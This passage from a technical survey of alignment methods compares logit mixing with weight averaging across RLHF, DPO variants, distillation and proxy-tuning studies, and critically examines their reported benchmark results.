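| Hybrid GSHF | one from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Logit-mixed sampler | current policy and the two mixtures | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The mixed sampler scores 7.4 points higher than vanilla DPO on Safe-RLHF and 5.4 points higher on Iterative-Prompt. Most of this gain comes from using the current policy's own responses, which on-policy DPO also does. Mixing adds 2.4 and 0.9 points over on-policy DPO, respectively, and the 0.9-point gain is smaller than the variation between runs.

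The same reward model labelled the pairs and decided the winners. Shi and colleagues chose this set-up to imitate a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. It suits a test of how fast training learns a given reward, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the responses. Shi and colleagues did not run standard chat benchmarks. They report that their method gave the best balance of reward and drift among the four.

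*PILAF* (2025) proposes a related sampler that interpolates between policies when generating pairs for people to label. In tests with 8-billion-parameter models, it needed fewer labels than other samplers to reach the same performance, although a reward model again provided the labels instead of people.

### Learning to beat a mixture

The mixture can also serve as an opponent. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the reward model with a preference model, which predicts how likely a person is to prefer one response to another. Unlike a single score, these predictions can represent circular preferences. In one of their examples, a third of people prefer response 2 to response 1, a third prefer 1 to 3 and a third prefer 3 to 2, and everyone is otherwise indifferent. Each response then gets two-thirds of the votes against one of the others and a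 third against the remaining one.

If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model gives response 1 a slightly higher score, and a policy trained for that score alone always produces response 1. Munos and colleagues instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, this policy produces each response about a third of the time. Their training objective also has a KL penalty of strength β, so the equilibrium stays near the reference.

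A natural way to find the equilibrium is self-play, where the policy learns to beat its own responses. But the policy may then circle around the equilibrium without settling, much as a player of rock-paper-scissors might keep switching moves. Older methods deal with this by averaging all the past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a language model. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, needs only the current policy πₜ and the reference π₀. At each step, the opponent is the geometric mixture

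gₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) × π₀(y)^(ηβ)

where η is the learning rate. The next policy is this mixture, with each response's probability multiplied by exp(η × its chance of beating the opponent), and then rescaled.

Munos and colleagues prove that if η shrinks at the right rate, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). Under this schedule, the reference's weight in the opponent is 2/(t + 2) at step t, so the first opponent is the reference and later ones are almost the current policy. The bound is loose when β is small. With β = 0.008, the value in their experiments, the bound falls below 1 nat only after about 125,000 steps.

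The version for language models keeps the mixing weight fixed and updates the policy by ordinary gradient steps. The current policy generates one response and the token-level mixture generates the other. Munos and colleagues leave the analysis of the token-level approximation's error to future work, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) still refers readers to that approximation. The gradient still includes a KL penalty towards the reference, so unlike in LAPO, limiting drift doesn't depend on the mixing.

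The experiments tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 770-million-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter preference model. PaLM 2 compared the trained models with one another. The table shows how often each model beat the self-play model.

| Opponent during training | Wins against the self-play model |
|---|---|
| Mixture, λ = 0.875 | 59.2% |
| Mixture, λ = 0.75 | 50.4% |
| Mixture, λ = 0.625 | 54.5% |
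| Mixture, λ = 0.5 | 49.9% |
| Mixture, λ = 0.375 | 45.1% |
| Mixture, λ = 0.25 | 31.0% |
| Reference only, λ = 0 | 21.1% |

Munos and colleagues recommend weights on the reference of 0.125 to 0.375 (λ = 0.875 to 0.625). Two of those three settings clearly beat self-play, and the middle one was level with it. This suggests that differences between training runs matter about as much as the weight in this range. Training against the reference alone was clearly worse. The self-play model did better even against the reference, according to both PaLM 2 and the preference model used in training, although beating the reference was the other run's only objective. The run against the reference had therefore not reached its optimum, possibly because an opponent that nearly always loses provides little information about which responses are best.

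The best mixture also beat an RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues warn against using this result to judge the two approaches, because one relies on a preference model and the other on a reward model, and the quality of each affects the result.

### When both responses come from the mixture

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, combined this idea with IPO, a relative of DPO. For each pair of responses, IPO trains the log-ratio of the preferred response to exceed the other's by a fixed amount, 1/(2β), whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. They prove that when both responses come from the current policy, IPO has the same expected gradient as self-play in the penalised game. Their new method, IPO-MD, samples both responses from the mixture and updates the probabilities of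 both.

At the point where IPO-MD stops changing, the policy π satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( P(y beats g)/β )

where g is the mixture π^λ × π₀^(1−λ), after rescaling. Nash-MD with a fixed weight has the same stopping point. To see what the mixture itself is, raise both sides to the power λ and multiply by π₀^(1−λ):

g(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( λ P(y beats g)/β )

This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium at a KL strength of β/λ, so the relation between λ and KL strength that DeRa uses for rewards also holds for preferences. With a fixed λ, the trained policy is the best reply to the mixture, but only the mixture is an equilibrium, and under a stronger KL penalty than the one used in training. At λ = 0.75 and β = 1, for example, the mixture is the equilibrium at a strength of 1.33. Anyone who wants the equilibrium has to keep sampling from the mixture after training or let λ approach 1 during training,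 which Munos and colleagues suggest as a next step.

Calandriello and colleagues compared the methods on summarisation, again with a 770-million-parameter policy. They tuned each method separately, trained it three times and used PaLM 2 as the judge. IPO-MD beat online DPO in 60.0% of comparisons, the Nash-MD policy in 60.8% and ordinary RLHF in 77.8%. But IPO without mixing did just as well, beating the same three methods 60.8%, 62.1% and 79.1% of the time. In direct comparisons, IPO without mixing beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Mixing therefore had no measurable benefit, and IPO-MD's advantage over the other methods seems to come from IPO's loss. They tried only two mixing weights, λ = 0.875 and 0.75, on a single task.

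### Mixing a student with its teacher

In distillation, a student model learns to match the token probabilities of a teacher. On-policy distillation does this on text that the student writes, so the student gets guidance on its own mistakes. However, a weak student may rarely write anything worth continuing. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore proposes generating the text from a distribution that favours tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, within a limited KL divergence from the student. Finding this distribution has the same form as RLHF with a KL penalty, where the student is the reference model. The solution is a geometric mixture of student and teacher whose weight depends on the text so far.

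Zhang, Hans and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of mixture to reinforcement learning, so that a small model can learn from a stronger one on problems where all its own attempts would fail. The teacher's weight declines during training, which gradually moves the mixture toward the student's own distribution. Because the text is sampled from the mixture and not from the student alone, they correct the updates by importance sampling, which reweights each sample by how much more or less likely it is under the student than under the mixture. These importance weights can vary widely when the two models' distributions differ, which makes the updates noisier.

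*β-OPSD* (2026) compared training on text from a student–teacher mixture with training on the student's own text, using a teacher that has information the student lacks. On competition mathematics, the two led to similar improvements. The recommended version of the method leaves out the mixture because it requires two models at every token and the corrections add noise.

Mixing can also stabilise the teacher. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher also sees feedback on the student's attempt, and the student learns to predict the same tokens without that feedback. The teacher changes whenever the student learns, so errors could reinforce themselves. To prevent this, they replace the current teacher with the closest distribution that stays within a fixed KL divergence of the initial teacher.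 This distribution is a geometric mixture of the current and initial teachers.

Here the mixture does limit drift, because λ, the weight on the current teacher, adjusts to meet the limit. Suppose the initial teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, the current teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01, and the drift limit is 0.1 nats. The largest permitted λ is about 0.21, which gives the first token a probability of 0.72. If the current teacher becomes more extreme, at 0.9999 and 0.0001, λ has to fall to 0.10, and the mixture stays the same. If λ stayed at 0.21, drift would triple to about 0.3 nats. A fixed weight would therefore leave the teacher with the same weakness as LAPO.

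*Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) adopts the same mixed teacher and notes that it approaches a frozen copy of the initial teacher as the limit tightens. Both papers also offer an alternative teacher that averages the model's parameters during training. According to Hübotter and colleagues, the averaged teacher takes extra memory but no extra running time. The mixed teacher needs another pass through the initial model, but no extra memory if training already keeps that model loaded for a KL penalty.

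## Is it better to average outputs or weights?

Logit mixing has to run at least two models for every token. Weight averaging avoids this by combining the models' parameters, which are also called weights, before any text is generated. For each parameter of the reference model, θ₀, and the matching parameter of the trained model, θ₁, a program computes

θ = (1 − λ) θ₀ + λ θ₁

Averaging the weights of two models produces one model with the same size and speed as either original. Both models must have the same architecture, and in practice one has to be trained from the other or both from a common starting point. Logit mixing only needs a shared vocabulary, so it can combine the 7- and 13-billion-parameter TÜLU models, which weight averaging can't.

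*Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed weight averaging for several objectives. Developers train one model for each reward, all from the same starting model, then interpolate the models' parameters to set the balance between rewards. MOD interpolates the models' logits instead.

### When the two methods agree

The last step of a language model multiplies a list of internal values, h, by a matrix W to produce the logits. If training changes only this matrix, both models compute the same h, and

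(1 − λ) W₀h + λ W₁h = ( (1 − λ) W₀ + λ W₁ ) h

The left side is logit mixing and the right side is weight averaging, so the two are the same in this case, as Shi and colleagues note.

Training usually changes earlier layers too, and the equality then fails. Suppose a tiny network computes a logit as a × b, where a and b are parameters in successive layers. Both are 1 in the reference model and 2 in the trained model, so the logits are 1 and 4. At λ = 0.5, logit mixing gives 2.5. Weight averaging sets both parameters to 1.5 and gives 2.25. The difference between the weight-averaged logit and the mixed one is

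−λ(1 − λ) × (change in a) × (change in b)

If training had moved each parameter by only 0.1, the difference would be 0.0025. In any smooth network, the difference shrinks roughly with the square of the change in the parameters, so averaging outputs and averaging weights should give similar results after light fine-tuning.

Shi and colleagues use an example from attention layers to show that weight averaging can also fail when two models compute the same thing in different ways. An attention layer computes how much each earlier token matters by multiplying "queries" by "keys". Reversing the sign of the two matrices that produce them leaves the product unchanged, so the model behaves as before. But averaging the original matrices equally with the reversed ones gives zero, and the layer then attends to every token equally. Logit mixing is unaffected, because the two models' outputs are identical.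 Fine-tuning is unlikely to reverse whole matrices, which is one reason to average only models that share a starting point.

### What the theorem on combined rewards proves

Rewarded soups rely on the hypothesis that the best policy for any balance of rewards lies somewhere among the interpolated models. However, Shi and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that for the usual KL penalty and most of the alternatives they consider, there are rewards, a reference model and a network for which no interpolation gives the best policy.

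A network with a single parameter shows how interpolating weights can miss the best policy for the average of two rewards. Suppose the best policy for the first reward is at 0, the best for the second is at 1, and the best for their average is at 2. If the values between 0 and 1 all give other policies, interpolation cannot produce the one at 2. Mixing the logits of the first two policies equally produces it exactly if each response is a single token.

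In the theorem, the network can be any continuous function of its parameters, so the result doesn't show how often fine-tuned language models fail in this way or how much reward they lose. It also doesn't show that token-level logit mixing would do better, since that method has its own error on longer responses. Shi and colleagues also warn that even when the best policy is among the interpolated models, its mixing weights may not match the desired balance of rewards. Developers can deal with this by testing several interpolations instead of assuming that equal weights give equal influence.

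### Direct comparisons

Liu and colleagues also tried weight averaging in their Zephyr-7B experiment. It worked, but they report that it scored lower on MT-Bench than logit mixing did. They show the scores only in a graph.

Shi and colleagues compared MOD with rewarded soups on several tasks. MOD generally reached better combinations of rewards on Reddit summaries, and it clearly did better for every pair of objectives in the assistant experiment. In the safety experiment, it generally did better with each of four divergences used as the training penalty.

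Shi and colleagues report that MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of rewarded soups when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour were weighted equally. MOD's average reward was 0.44, so if the percentage refers to this average, the soup scored about 0.39. The gap of 0.05 is small compared with the differences between the single models, whose averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.66. The percentage also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every reward would reduce the advantage to 3.6% without changing any model's behaviour.

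The difference is much clearer when one mixing weight is negative. In the safety experiment, Shi and colleagues gave the model trained for better answers a weight of up to 5 and the model trained for safer answers a negative weight. As the weights went from 1 and 0 to 5 and −4, MOD's harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, while its helpfulness score stayed between 7.28 and 8.68. Its answers became more harmful but remained readable. In the published example at 5 and −4, the soup only repeated the word "Start".

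The tiny network suggests why. Its gap between the two methods is proportional to λ(1 − λ), which is at most 0.25 when λ is between 0 and 1 but is −20 at λ = 5. The gap at λ = 5 is therefore 80 times the size of the largest gap between 0 and 1. Real networks are more complicated, but weight averaging is riskier for extrapolation than for interpolation.

### Recovering abilities lost in RLHF

Despite these results, weight averaging has performed well against methods other than logit mixing. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied how RLHF can damage abilities a model already has. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then repeatedly fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring of several sampled responses. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension got worse.

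Averaging the parameters from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between reward and lost abilities than nearly every alternative, including stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters and training only a small set of added parameters. Lin and colleagues reported similar conclusions about a KL penalty in PPO in further tests. Mixing some of the pretraining data back in did worse than weight averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much of it as RLHF data.

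Weight averaging also allows a different λ for each layer, which has no direct counterpart in logit mixing. Lin and colleagues divided the network's 26 layers into three groups and found that averaging only the group nearest the input improved both reward and reading comprehension. This does more than weaken the training, because moving back towards the reference along the path of best policies always lowers the training reward. They suggest that the early layers represent basic features, such as word meanings, that both kinds of task can use.

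They then searched for the best λ for each group while keeping the average λ fixed. This worked better than using a single λ. Dividing the network into six or nine groups instead of three raised reward but lowered reading comprehension. The table compares two existing chat models before and after this kind of averaging. The win rate is against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, and higher is better in every row.

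| Test | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 8.10% | 9.32% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Reading | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

All the scores improve, but only slightly. The larger gain in win rate equals about ten of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Lin and colleagues recommend an averaging ratio of 0.2. Their formula puts this weight on the trained model, but the rewards in their graphs suggest that it belongs to the earlier model, which would make λ = 0.8.

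*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) applies model merging to another problem caused by alignment, the loss of calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less closely.

### WARP

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) averages parameters at three stages of RLHF. First, during training, the KL penalty measures drift from a running average of the policy's recent parameters instead of from the fixed SFT model. This average moves 1% of the distance to the current policy at each step, so the restraint loosens gradually. Next, *WARP* merges two or more policies trained in separate runs. Finally, it interpolates between the merged policy and the model that training started from.

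The merging stage uses spherical interpolation, because simple averaging pulls the result towards the starting model. Ramé and colleagues found that separate training runs change the parameters in nearly perpendicular directions. The average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is 71% as long as each change. Spherical interpolation restores the full length by giving each trained model a weight of 0.71 and the starting model a weight of −0.41. This resembles logit mixing when the trained models' weights sum to more than 1. Spherical interpolation gave higher rewards than simple averaging, with slightly more drift.

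Drift may also affect the comparison between MOD and rewarded soups. Simple averaging of several models tends to reduce drift as well as reward, so the soup may have scored lower partly because it stayed closer to the reference model. Shi and colleagues didn't measure drift, so we can't tell.

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B and measured reward and drift from the SFT model. With the SFT model as the fixed anchor, reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. Without a penalty, drift reached 200 nats after about 1,000 steps. The moving anchor gave a better trade-off between reward and drift, although the fixed-anchor run at β = 0.01 matched it at low drift. However, a policy trained with the moving anchor is no longer the optimum under a fixed-strength penalty on drift from the SFT model, so we can't use β/λ to work out which KL strength an interpolation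 corresponds to.

Ramé and colleagues interpolated the merged policy back towards the SFT model and got more reward at the same drift than from checkpoints saved during the original runs. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty does no better than early stopping, and if this extended to mixtures, we would expect interpolation to do no better than those checkpoints. But Gao and colleagues measured gold reward, whereas Ramé and colleagues used the reward model that guided training. They had no stronger model to check it against, and they acknowledge that policies can exploit it at high drift.

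They therefore also compared responses side by side, scoring each comparison from −1.5 to 1.5. Against Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, a single policy with the moving anchor averaged 0.07. One round of WARP raised the average to 0.13, and repeating the procedure from an interpolated model raised it to 0.18 after three rounds. After five rounds it was 0.17.

These gains required about five times as many training steps as a single run of 9,000. The first three rounds had two runs each, at 9,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps per run, for a total of 46,000. WARP also beat Google's Gemma 7B 1.1 on six benchmarks, including GSM8K, where it scored 66.8% against 55.6%, but the two models were trained differently, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

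### An averaged reference model

An average of two models' weights can also serve as the reference model for measuring drift. In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) trained two SFT models on the same data with different random seeds. They started PPO from one of them but penalised drift from the average of the two. Before any RLHF, the average earned more reward than either SFT model, and reward was highest when the two were weighted equally.

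The table shows SALSA's win rates against ordinary PPO in percent, using the best β for each method and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.50 | 54.01 | 50.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.89 | 54.40 | 52.40 |
| Gemma-2B | 57.19 | 53.7 | 50.68 |

SALSA won all nine comparisons, but most of the margins are small enough that each could be due to chance. MT-Bench, for example, has only 80 questions with two turns each, so a win rate has a standard error of about four points. Chegini and colleagues also report that the averaged reference allowed more drift, so some of the gain may come from the extra drift.

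Logit mixing is an alternative here too. The work on multiple reference models showed that penalising drift from both SFT models is equivalent to using their geometric mixture as the reference. Chegini and colleagues did not test this approach, which takes two reference passes for each training response, while SALSA takes one.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies compares the two methods at equal reward, drift and computation. Liu et al. and Shi et al. compared them directly, but logit mixing used two or three times as much computation to generate each token. Ramé et al. measured both reward and drift, but their main experiments don't include logit mixing.

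The modest advantage of logit mixing over weight averaging in current studies might disappear if both methods used equal computation. In the time that a mixture of two models takes to write one response, a weight-averaged model can write two, and a reward model can pick the better one. If rewards are normally distributed, this raises the average reward by 0.56 standard deviations and moves the output only 0.19 nats from the averaged model. However, scoring the responses takes some extra computation, and any errors in the reward model would affect the choice.

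The two methods may also work better together. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, studied image classifiers trained from different random starting points. They reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. For their ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the usual width, moving one network's parameters 10% of the way towards the matched network's raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. The same move without reordering lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving in a random direction had almost no effect. Averaging both weights and predictions gave higher accuracy than averaging logits alone. The gains are small and the experiments didn't involve language models or RLHF, but the results suggest that the two kinds of averaging aren't interchangeable.

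### What each option costs

The table is for a reference model and a trained model, each with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes per parameter. It leaves out the memory each model needs for the text it is processing.

| Option | Extra training | Passes per token | Memory for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit mixing, two full models | none | 2 | 28 GB |
| Logit mixing, shared adapter | none | 2 | just over 14 GB |
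| Weight averaging | none | 1 | 14 GB |
| Distilled mixture | one distillation run | 1 | 14 GB |
| Retraining at the chosen KL strength | one RLHF run | 1 | 14 GB |

An adapter is a small set of trained parameters added to a frozen model. In the common low-rank form, it adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 parameters, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million. A program can therefore keep one copy of the model and run it with and without the adapter. Shi and colleagues suggest this as a way to save memory, but each model in the mixture still needs a separate pass. Adapters can be averaged too, but averaging the thin matrices separately isn't the same as averaging their products, for the same reason that the two-parameter example gave 2.25 instead of 2.5.

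Weight averaging loses some of its advantage when users want different settings. Ten values of λ require ten merged models, which take up 140 GB in total, unless the program merges the parameters again for each request. Logit mixing can serve all ten values with the same 28 GB and can change λ partway through a response.

Distillation turns a mixture into a single model by training a student to imitate it. Generating text from the mixture takes two forward passes per token, and training the student on that text takes the equivalent of about three more, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass. Distilling on 10 million tokens therefore takes the equivalent of about 50 million forward passes. The student then needs one pass per token instead of two, so distillation saves compute overall once the student has generated more than about 50 million tokens.

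A student trained to match the mixture's probabilities one token at a time also learns its token-level error. Sequential Monte Carlo could first correct the sampled responses, and training the student on the corrected text would make it approximate the exact mixture. Each distillation token would take more compute to generate, but the finished model wouldn't be slower.

Liu and colleagues recommend using mixing to choose a KL strength, then retraining only at that strength. Their summarisation experiment covered six strengths, which would ordinarily take six training runs. With mixing, one run is enough to test all six, and a second produces the final model. This assumes that the retrained model will perform as well as the mixture. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the retrained model fell well short of the mixture. Distilling the mixture would be more likely to keep the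 gain in such a case.

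## What does the logit difference between two models show about what training taught?

Logit mixing can apply the effects of tuning a small model to a larger, untuned model. A program subtracts the small model's logits before tuning from its logits after tuning, then adds the difference to the large model's logits. The large model may then behave as if it had been tuned too, but the experiments support a narrower conclusion than that the difference contains what tuning teaches.

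### Carrying a difference from a small model to a large one

Let z_L be the logits of the large untuned model, and z₀ and z₁ those of the small model before and after tuning. The mixture is

z(t) = z_L(t) + λ ( z₁(t) − z₀(t) )

The weights 1, λ and −λ sum to one, as they do in DExperts. Replacing the large model with the small untuned one turns the formula into ordinary logit mixing.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, justify the formula with the implicit reward. If the small tuned model is the best policy for a reward r at KL strength β, its log-ratio gives r(y)/β up to a constant. The best policy for the same reward with the large model as the reference is then

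π(y) ∝ π_L(y) exp( r(y)/β ) ∝ π_L(y) × π₁(y)/π₀(y)

This assumes that tuning would have given the large model the same implicit reward. That is plausible for RLHF with a fixed reward model, which scores text the same way whichever model wrote it. It is less plausible for SFT, because a large model that already writes much like the demonstrations needs to change less than a small one.

Even with a shared reward and perfect training, the formula is exact only for whole responses. At the optimum, the log-ratio for a single token depends on the expected reward from the rest of the response, which may be much higher for a large model than for a small one. Suppose a problem has an easy method, which either model completes correctly 20% of the time, and a hard method, which the small model completes correctly 10% of the time and the large model 80%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β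 = 0.25, the best small policy roughly halves the odds of starting the hard method, while the best large policy nearly quadruples them. Adding the small model's difference token by token would therefore make the large model less likely to start the hard method, when it should become more likely.

### Varying pretraining and fine-tuning separately

Mitchell and colleagues used the formula, which they call emulated fine-tuning, to study what each stage of training contributes. With Llama-2, they compared four systems: the ordinary chat models with 7 and 70 billion parameters (7B and 70B), the 70B base model with the 7B models' difference added, and the 7B base model with the 70B models' difference added. They repeated the comparison with Llama-1 and Falcon models. Each system answered 256 prompts from everyday dialogues and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted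 factual errors in the answers and estimated the chance that a critical user would be satisfied.

Using a larger base model with the small models' logit difference mostly improved factuality, and closed nearly 70% of the factuality gap between the small and large chat models. Taking the difference from larger models mostly improved helpfulness. These results fit the common view that models learn facts in pretraining and learn how to respond to users in fine-tuning.

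Only the Llama-2 chat models had been through RLHF, while the others had supervised fine-tuning alone. The measure of factuality is also rough. GPT-4 found an error in about half of 100 answers, and human raters agreed with it on whether an answer contained one only 61% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

### How much of the tuning gap proxy-tuning closes

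Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), a different group from DeRa's developers, tested the same formula at λ = 1 on standard benchmarks in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. They call the method proxy-tuning. In the main experiment, they added the logit difference between the Llama-2 7B chat and base models to the logits of the 13B and 70B base models. The table shows the 70B results in percent. Higher is better except for toxic output.

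| Test | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM, accuracy | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic output | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu, Han and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 91.1% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13B and 88.1% at 70B. These averages make proxy-tuning look better than it is, because an untuned base model hardly follows instructions. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the 70B gap. A stricter test uses the 7B chat model's score as the starting point. Proxy-tuning covers 70% of the distance from there to the 70B chat model's score on AlpacaFarm, which tests open-ended instructions, but only 31% on the GSM mathematics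 problems and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave truthful answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the chat model. Its answers were informative almost as often as the chat model's. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights, which proxy-tuning does not do, can damage its knowledge. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the chat model scored nine points higher.

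Proxy-tuning was least useful for code. With a 7B Llama model specialised in Python as the tuned model, proxy-tuning raised the 13B base model's score on one coding test from 33.7% to 65.7%, but the 7B specialist alone scored 68.9%. Only one of the four proxy-tuned results on code beat the specialist. Liu, Han and colleagues suspect that a larger amount of general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised.

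A logit difference can transfer very specific behaviors. In one experiment, a 7B model was trained on GSM solutions, which put four hash symbols before the final answer. When the difference between its logits with and without this training was added to those of larger base models, at least 99.7% of their answers followed this format, although the larger models had never trained on it.

They also measured which tokens changed most on GSM with the 13B model. The difference raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on the left-hand sides of equations, which set up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right-hand sides, which give the result. They conclude that tuning mainly affects reasoning and style rather than knowledge. Part of the gap may arise because the base model already assigns high probability to the results, which leaves less room for an increase.

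### Transferring gains in reasoning

*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to reasoning models. It uses Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, not human feedback. It adds the logit difference between the trained and base 14B models to the 32B base model, then compares the result with a 32B model trained in the same way. The table gives accuracy in percent on six sets of mathematics problems.

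| Test | 32B base | 14B after RL | 32B base plus 14B difference | 32B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 |
| AMC | 52.5 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| GSM8K | 93.1 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

On average, the mixture recovered 84.8% of the gain from training the 32B model directly. The trained 14B model alone would recover about 65%, so the large base model contributed something. It contributed least on the hardest problems, those in AIME, where the mixture covered only 30% of the gap between the trained 14B and 32B models. When the logit difference came from a 7B pair instead, the average recovery fell to 63.4%.

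Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, took the logit difference from a much smaller model, with 1.5B parameters, that had learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Adding this difference to the logits of Qwen2.5-32B raised average accuracy over six tests of mathematics, science and code from 35.0% to 42.5%. That is 45% of the gain from fine-tuning the 32B model on 1,000 examples of long reasoning, and 30% of the gain from fine-tuning it on 800,000. On one algebra problem, the small model answered 100 and the large one 55, but the mixture tried several approaches and reached the correct answer, 15.

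Their results with small models trained by reinforcement learning are weaker. In two such experiments, accuracy on the AIME tests rose by 1.7 to 2.9 points, or four to seven more correct answers out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts at each).

The small model can also learn to correct a particular large model. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues trained theirs with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, where one model's answer was right and the other's was wrong. This raised the mixture's average gain over the large model from 21.5% to 24.2%. Performance on coding got slightly worse, probably because all the pairs were about mathematics.

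The models need not come from the same family. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues matched tokens with similar spellings and used the same Qwen difference to improve Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models on MATH-500 by up to 25.9 points. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids token matching by converting every model's predictions to bytes. In that paper, adding the difference from a 1B OLMo pair to Llama-3.1-8B gave better results than either the Llama base model or the small tuned model.

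### Personal preferences from prompts

A useful logit difference doesn't have to come from training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, obtain one by giving the same small model two different instructions, such as "You are an AI assistant" and "You are an emotional AI assistant". Comparing the two sets of logits shows how the model's output changes when it tries to be emotional. With one difference for each attribute i, the personalised mixture is

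z(t) = z_L(t) + (1/β) Σᵢ pᵢ ( zᵢ(t) − z₀(t) )

where zᵢ comes from the instruction that names the attribute, z₀ from the plain instruction, and pᵢ is the user's weight on the attribute.

The program calculates the weights from pairs of responses that the user has compared. For each attribute, it adds up how much more its instruction raises the log-probability of the preferred response than of the rejected one, then rescales the totals so that their squares sum to one. This requires no training. The program tries about 40 attributes and keeps the seven with the largest weights, positive or negative. For one person who used chatbots to learn a language, "concise" had a high positive weight and "old-fashioned" a negative one.

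Drift is simple enough to work with few comparisons. With 50 comparisons, it predicted preferences better than a reward model trained on 500. With 100, its responses beat those of the unmodified model 61% to 63% of the time, while the best alternative won 55% or 56%. These results are for synthetic personas whose preferences GPT-4 supplied. Kim and colleagues also tested how well Drift predicted the choices of six real users, but those users did not judge the responses it generated.

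The program computes each weight separately, so it would count the same preference twice for near-synonyms such as "concise" and "brief". A high weight also shows only that the user's choices correlate with an attribute, not that the attribute caused them.

### Steering a large model with a small aligned one

Running three models for every token is slow. Speculative sampling can speed this up by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. In emulated fine-tuning, the small chat model can write the draft because it picks the same token as the full mixture most of the time. This raised the speed of a Llama-2 mixture on the Reddit questions from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens a second without changing its output. The 70B chat model alone ran at 9.3 tokens a second.

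Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, build the alignment into the checking step. A small model trained with DPO writes the draft. The program accepts each token with probability

min( 1, π_L(t)/π₀(t) )

where π₀ is the small model before DPO. If it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from a distribution that favours tokens the draft proposes too rarely. The aim is to sample from π_L × π₁/π₀, the same three-model mixture as before.

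The proof that the method gives the best RLHF policy assumes that the probabilities in this product sum to one, which in general they don't. If π₀ gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and π₁ and π_L both give them 0.8 and 0.2, the correct mixture gives the first token 94%, but the algorithm produces it 92% of the time. The proof also doesn't account for the error from mixing one token at a time.

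The table shows the average scores a separate reward model gave to responses on a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Best-of-n uses ten samples for Llama and five for the OPT models.

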